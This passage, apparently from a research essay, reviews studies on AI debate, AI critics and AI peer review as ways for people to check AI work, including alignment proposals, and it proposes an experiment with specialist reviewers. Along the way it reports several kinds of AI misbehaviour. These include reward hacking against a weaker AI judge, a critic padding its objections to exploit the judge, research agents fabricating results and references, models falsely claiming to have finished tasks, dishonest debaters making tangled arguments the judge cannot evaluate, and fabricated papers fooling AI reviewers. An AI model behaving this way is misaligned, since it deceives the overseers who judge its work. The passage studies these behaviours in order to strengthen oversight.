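Neither pair of researchers measured whether the warnings also made people reject accurate information. They measured opinions on political questions, where usually neither side is simply right. Orchinik and Rand also measured trust in AI in general, which fell by less than one point out of 100, possibly by chance. That is mildly encouraging, but people can trust AI as much as before and still discount true claims from the AI they are talking to. The researchers leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

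In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its arguments for wrong ones lowered it by 15.1. If a warning halved both effects and the AI were right 80% of the time, people would gain 3.4 points on average instead of 6.7, so the warning would do harm. If the AI were right less than about 55% of the time, such a warning would reduce the damage, but people would do better still without the AI.

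A warning that lowers readers' trust in true and false claims equally is therefore useful mainly as a hedge when nobody knows how often the AI is right. Researchers could test whether real warnings also help readers tell true claims from false ones by repeating the quiz with a group that reads a warning first.

### Two AIs and a judge

A warning gives readers a reason to doubt everything an AI tells them, but an opposing AI can point out which claim is wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. Each AI succeeds only if the judge picks its answer, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

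Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Then the judge read the whole exchange and chose an answer.

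For comparison, the researchers had a single AI argue for one answer, which was correct half the time, and answer questions about it. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing the single AI, and 60% with no help. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive without retraining the debaters or using the answer key. They had a model write several versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. They measured these trends only with AI judges, and the results for people come from the most persuasive debaters.

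The two trends differ because a debate depends on the gap between the two sides. The researchers rated debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If E₁ is the rating of the debater with the right answer and E₂ that of the debater with the wrong one, the judge picks the right answer with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

If both debaters gain 200 points, the probability that the right answer wins doesn't change. If two equal debaters improve and the one with the right answer gains 100 points more, that probability rises from 50% to 64%. In the experiment, better persuaders did gain more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. A single adviser has no opponent to argue against it. If it always convinced the judge, the judge would be right half the time, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

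The marked quotations probably mattered a lot. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the right one had picked poor quotations.

Other early studies were less encouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not help readers with hard questions of the same kind. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with human debaters but not with AI ones. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, and the judges often did as well answering the question on their own. Part of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore come from debaters showing the judge a text the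 judge can't otherwise see. A reviewer already has the ten-page proposal and needs help checking it.

### Debates on health, science and technology

Two more recent experiments had people judge debates about factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both had scientific sources to cite, and the judge could question them.

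*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote three turns of up to 100 words each. The study had 507 participants, and those in the debate groups each read one debate.

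| Questions | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge can't read (2024) | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

The "before" figure in the first row comes from people who answered without help. In the other rows, the same people answered twice.

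In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser had a truth advantage of 24 points but still lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%. When it disagreed with the judge, it persuaded over 75% of the judges who had been wrong and 51% of those who had been right. But more of these judges had started out right than wrong, so the adviser changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who started out wrong. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was about 5 points higher with debate than with a single adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

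The science and technology result is weaker than it looks. People in the debate group began almost 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing and ended about 8 points above it, so roughly half of their gain could have occurred if the debates had merely confused them into guessing. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no outside expert checked them. In a version where the final question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be chance.

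Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate answers from the same judges. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgements were that confident. When the researchers combined several people's separate answers, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

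Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that these models already knew many of the answers and so had little to gain.

### AI critics

A critic can help a judge without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's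 first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Before relying on a critic, a team can test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections.

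In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on hard maths problems and rewarded it only for convincing a weaker AI judge. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as in approval training. With a critic, the model and the critic split the reward in proportion to the judge's eight votes, so if six votes went to the solution, the model earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

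Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model that learned from the answer key. It also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge.

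Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes made up problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

Scientific peer review is closer to judging a research proposal. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 reviewer comments on 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The share of comments they rated correct, significant and well supported was higher for the AI reviewers than for the top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also made valid criticisms that the human reviewers missed.

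*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that the difficulty in reviewing has moved from finding objections to deciding which ones hold up. It reports that AI feedback led reviewers to revise real reports in a large randomised study at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. For example, a critic may accuse researchers of training a model on their test data when the paper documents that they kept the training and test data separate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human reviewers attend to. Reviewers who work through a long list of AI objections may have no time left to look for problems the AI missed.

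### Flaws that no opponent exposes

Debate is least certain to work when the judge lacks the knowledge to follow it. A dishonest debater may then make a persuasive argument that is too tangled for the judge to evaluate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. They have proposed stricter forms of debate to reduce this risk, but mostly in theoretical work.

An opponent also can't point out a flaw it doesn't detect. Both debaters in these experiments were copies of one model, so they would share any error that came from its training. The AI reviewers' objections to the Nature papers overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so adding an AI reviewer brings fewer new objections than adding a human one.

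*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study on questions without right answers, found that debaters were more persuasive when defending what they already believed. If the same holds for factual questions, two copies of a model that holds a false belief would give the judge a strong case for the falsehood and a weak one for the truth.

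Panels of AI judges have a similar weakness. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge alone in holding the wrong answer. Seven copies did no better than three. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, judges alone in holding the wrong answer were the ones more likely to give it up, and discussion helped more.

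Bowkis and colleagues raise a different concern, that debate has no good way to combine correlated findings. In the original proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one small part of it. That works for a long proof with one bad step, but not for their example of ten papers that all depend on one theory. A good opponent could help by naming the theory, but the debaters would still disagree about how likely it is to be wrong and how much the conclusion depends on it, and the judge couldn't settle that by checking a single step.

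### When a more persuasive AI helps the reader

Making an AI more persuasive without giving it an opponent made judges less accurate, so any benefit to the reader has to come from the opponent. With the merely persuasive explanation from the opening example, reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones. The table applies those rates to 100 proposals, 20 of them sound, and adds a critic, with invented figures for how many of the acceptances it persuades reviewers to reverse.

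| Critic | Flawed proposals it talks reviewers out of | Sound proposals it talks reviewers out of | Sound share of those still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Moderately persuasive | 55% | 20% | 33% |
| More persuasive, with objections nobody can check | 65% | 60% | 24% |
| More persuasive, with objections reviewers can check | 65% | 10% | 42% |

A critic improves the mix of acceptances if it removes a larger share of the flawed ones than of the sound ones. Making the critic more persuasive helps only if its true objections gain more persuasive force than its false ones do. In the third row the true objections gain less, which erases most of the improvement the critic made before.

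The experiments suggest conditions under which true objections will gain more than false ones. Readers need evidence they can check, such as the marked quotations, and they have to check it instead of repeating what the critic told them. The critic has to be better than the reader at recognising flaws and should not share the author's blind spots. Neither side should be able to win by writing more than the reader can read. The disagreement also has to depend on something the reader can judge.

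None of these studies varied how persuasive the debaters were and measured the effect on people. Researchers could test this by assigning critics of varying persuasiveness to comparable groups of reviewers. They would have to count rejections of both sound and flawed proposals, because a critic that persuaded reviewers to reject everything would look excellent if researchers counted only the flawed ones.

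## Whether the findings hold for researchers judging alignment proposals

Most participants in the experiments on persuasion and debate were students or members of the public, who spent a few minutes on a political question, a quiz or a short exchange between two AIs. An alignment proposal would go to specialists, who know the field, have days to decide and can run tests. Their reputations suffer if they approve something that fails. But they have no answer key, so they may never learn which of their decisions were wrong. Each of these differences should change how many proposals they accept.

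| What differs for specialists | Sound proposals they accept | Flawed proposals they accept |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | More | Fewer, if the knowledge covers the flaw |
| More time | More | Fewer, if they spend it checking |
| The chance to run experiments | More | Fewer, if an experiment could expose the flaw |
| Reputations at stake | Probably fewer | Probably fewer |
| No answer key | Unclear | More, because nobody corrects misplaced trust |

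Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of knowledge. In their political experiments, the AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile for knowledge of the issue, and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show whether the AI moved well-informed people less. Someone at the 75th percentile of an online sample is also far from a specialist.

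The quizzes by Jones and colleagues suggest that knowledge protects people mainly when they already know the answer. A specialist who has watched a training method fail is unlikely to approve it, but many alignment proposals will involve methods nobody has tried.

Time helps reviewers only if they have enough for every proposal. Spending a week on each of the 1,601 agent runs in Anthropic's study would take one person about 31 years.

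The effect of reputation is less clear. Claude misled quiz takers even when they were paid for correct answers, though researchers have more at stake in their careers than quiz takers had in a bonus. Fear of embarrassment may make reviewers stricter with all proposals, so that they reject some good ones. It could also make them more lenient if their team has already promised that the plan will work.

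The findings may still hold for researchers judging alignment proposals, because these researchers also have no answer key to check against. Quiz takers who got no feedback went on trusting an adviser that was always wrong. Researchers get feedback when an experiment fails, but not on whether a result from a weak model will hold for a much stronger one.

### Experts reading AI research on their own questions

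In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge AI research on questions they had just spent months answering themselves. Each expert had co-written one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in kind. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for graphics processors. A co-author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

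The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but both experts rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

The experts also scored the papers' clarity at 1 and 2 out of 4, although Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to rewrite them more accessibly. One expert found his agent's paper so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often obscured what the agent had done. In the political experiments, by contrast, the AI hedged less than the human persuaders. An AI that writes persuasively about politics can evidently still explain its own research badly.

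These results show that experts can confidently reject weak AI research, but the conditions made it unusually easy. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, and a team with such people would need the AI's answer less. They knew an AI had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also did little to oversell their work. They dropped their more marketable claims when experiments didn't support them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented results in the final papers. Because both papers were weak, the study can't show whether the experts would have accepted a sound one.

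Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the results. They published the expert reviews and the agents' code so that others can check their work.

The study also let each agent ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft. In fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' main objections, for instance that the agent had picked its examples by hand. But it mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had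 recommended accepting early drafts. A human team could make the same mistake if it received thirty objections and one favourable review.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected. Ten correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. But of the eleven who answered the questions about other problems, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors and seven wrongly expected them to cherry-pick results. This modestly supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern that experienced reviewers will look for the wrong mistakes in AI research.

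### Proofs that looked right to mathematicians

*Gödel Test* (Feldman and Karbasi, 2025) describes a more worrying case than a weak paper with unreadable prose, which is easy to reject. Feldman and Karbasi wrote five fairly simple conjectures in their own field, the mathematics of choosing the best set of items when the items partly duplicate one another. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5, which was new at the time, with one or two relevant papers.

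GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five conjectures. Its proofs for the other two were deeply flawed, but at first they looked plausible and even convincing to the two experts who had set the problems. The experts found the flaws only when they checked the proofs in detail, so in this small sample their first impressions were a poor guide to the model's failures. They tested only five conjectures because checking took so long.

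The experts' expectations were also an unreliable standard for judging answers. For one conjecture, GPT-5 derived a different result from the one they had predicted, and when they checked, they found that the model was right. A reviewer who dismissed any result that contradicted the experts' prediction would have rejected a correct proof. The experts had also expected the fifth problem to be easy, but afterwards they no longer had a clear conjecture about its answer.

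Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which makes mathematics a favourable case for expert review. Few alignment proposals can be checked that way. If a proposal uses honesty tests on a small model as evidence about a larger one, a reviewer can check the tests but can't check the inference to the larger model line by line.

Bowkis and colleagues cite these proofs alongside reports of models overselling incomplete work and falsely claiming to have finished tasks. They think such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

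### Reviewers who see only the paper

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what reviewers miss when they have only the text. Three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer judged each one from the manuscript alone. Three other AI reviewers then judged each paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers checked every paper against those files.

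| Agent and model | Accepted on the text alone | Text didn't match the code or results | False or faulty references | Average score, text only | Average score, with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 41% | 31% | 36% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13% | 5% | 8% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 5% | 77% | 72% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

The text-only reviewer accepted Claude Code's papers three times as often as Codex's, although Claude Code's were six times as likely to describe something other than what the agent had run. The preference was partly deserved, because fewer of Claude Code's papers had experiments too small to support a conclusion (26%, compared with 41% of Codex's). But once the reviewers could open the files, Claude Code's lead shrank from about half a point to a tenth of a point. Reading the text alone was still somewhat informative, since the agent that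 fabricated most also got the fewest acceptances.

Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. They checked the papers for honesty, not originality, because whether a number matches the results file has a clear answer. Persuasive writing is unlikely to sway a reviewer on this check, but the check can't show whether the agent ran the right experiment.

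The text-only reviewer was also poor at judging human work. Of 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, it would have accepted 76% of those that the conference accepted and 52% of those that the conference rejected. At the usual acceptance rate of about 32%, a paper that this reviewer accepts has a 41% chance of being one that the conference would accept.

AI reviewers do worse when an AI tries to deceive them. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted wholly fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%. The study used models that are now more than a year old.

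Human peer reviewers are a better comparison for an alignment team, but their verdicts are noisy too. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2025, one of three papers written by an automated system called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many such papers and announce only the successes.

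Peer review misses some mistakes, whoever wrote the paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. Most involved mathematics and formulas, and such mistakes don't always affect a paper's conclusion. The figure still suggests that reviewers at good venues don't check every line, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to.

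A team that used both people and several AI systems would catch more problems than a team that used only people or only AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of Nature-family papers, 26% of the issues were raised only by the AI reviewers.

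The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting something false. AI reviewers may therefore be worst at catching misleading omissions, which an instruction to be accurate doesn't prevent either. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems that caught the most errors may also have raised the most bad objections.

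### An experiment with specialists

None of these studies had specialists judge both sound and flawed alignment proposals that the same AI had explained. Kirgis and colleagues included no sound papers to compare with the weak ones. Feldman and Karbasi used both good and bad proofs, but for only five problems, which the judges had written themselves.

Researchers could run such an experiment now, using proposals whose flaws they already know. For example, a proposal could use real data from Anthropic's study to recommend the prompt-injection method as a general defence, even though it worked on only one benchmark. Researchers could also use projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, including some whose conclusions later work overturned.

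Experimenters could create further flaws by altering sound proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. An altered proposal might leave out a failed run, give a test file a name that reveals its purpose, or claim without support that a result from a weak model applies to a stronger one. Some of the flaws should be omissions, given what Litvak found. Each reviewer would see either the original or the altered version of a proposal, but not both.

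The same AI would explain all the proposals, and the researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of three conditions. In the first, reviewers would get only the proposal, its code and its data. In the second, the AI would write a dozen explanations and a separate model would pick the one reviewers were most likely to accept. In the third, that model would instead pick the explanation most likely to lead reviewers to the right verdict. It would have to learn to do this from verdicts on other proposals, with no information about which test proposals were flawed. Half the reviewers in each condition could also run experiments.

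The main measures would be the shares of sound and flawed proposals that reviewers accept. Reviewers who reject a proposal should also name its flaw, because someone who expects flaws can reject a flawed proposal for the wrong reason. All reviewers should rate the clarity of each explanation, so that the researchers can compare the ratings with the verdicts.

These invented results show what each side would predict. Each cell gives the share of sound proposals accepted, then the share of flawed ones.

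| Explanation | If explaining and persuading are one skill | If developers can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% |
| Picked to win acceptance | 85%, 65% | 85%, 65% |
| Picked to help reviewers judge | 85%, 60% | 85%, 15% |

Both sides expect reviewers to accept more flawed proposals when explanations are picked to win acceptance. They disagree about explanations picked to help reviewers judge the proposals. If explaining and persuading are one skill, picking for either goal selects much the same text, and reviewers do no better with the explanation than without it. If the skills are separable, an explanation picked to help reviewers should point them to the weak step in a flawed proposal.

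Bowkis and colleagues would probably expect a mixed result. The right-hand column might hold for flaws that a test can expose, and the left-hand column for flaws in how the proposal interprets its evidence. The researchers should therefore report results for the two kinds of flaw separately, because an average could make an AI look safe when it only explains testable claims well. Results from the reviewers who could run experiments would also show how much the explanation matters once people can check claims for themselves.

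Such a study would take a lot of researchers' time. Sixty researchers who each judged twelve proposals would give 720 verdicts, including 120 on flawed proposals in each condition. The margin of error on the difference between two conditions could then be as large as 13 points, or larger because each person judges several proposals. The study could detect a difference the size of the one in the last row of the table, but not a small one. At a day per proposal, the reviews would take roughly twelve times the 469 hours that scientists spent on the Nature-family reviews.

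The reviewers would also know that some of the proposals were flawed, and might read more suspiciously than a team reading the work of an agent it has come to trust. The researchers could measure this effect by telling some groups that most proposals are sound. Flaws that no expert has yet recognised would be harder to address. Reviewers who accepted proposals with those flaws would be counted as right, so the measured false acceptance rate would be too low.
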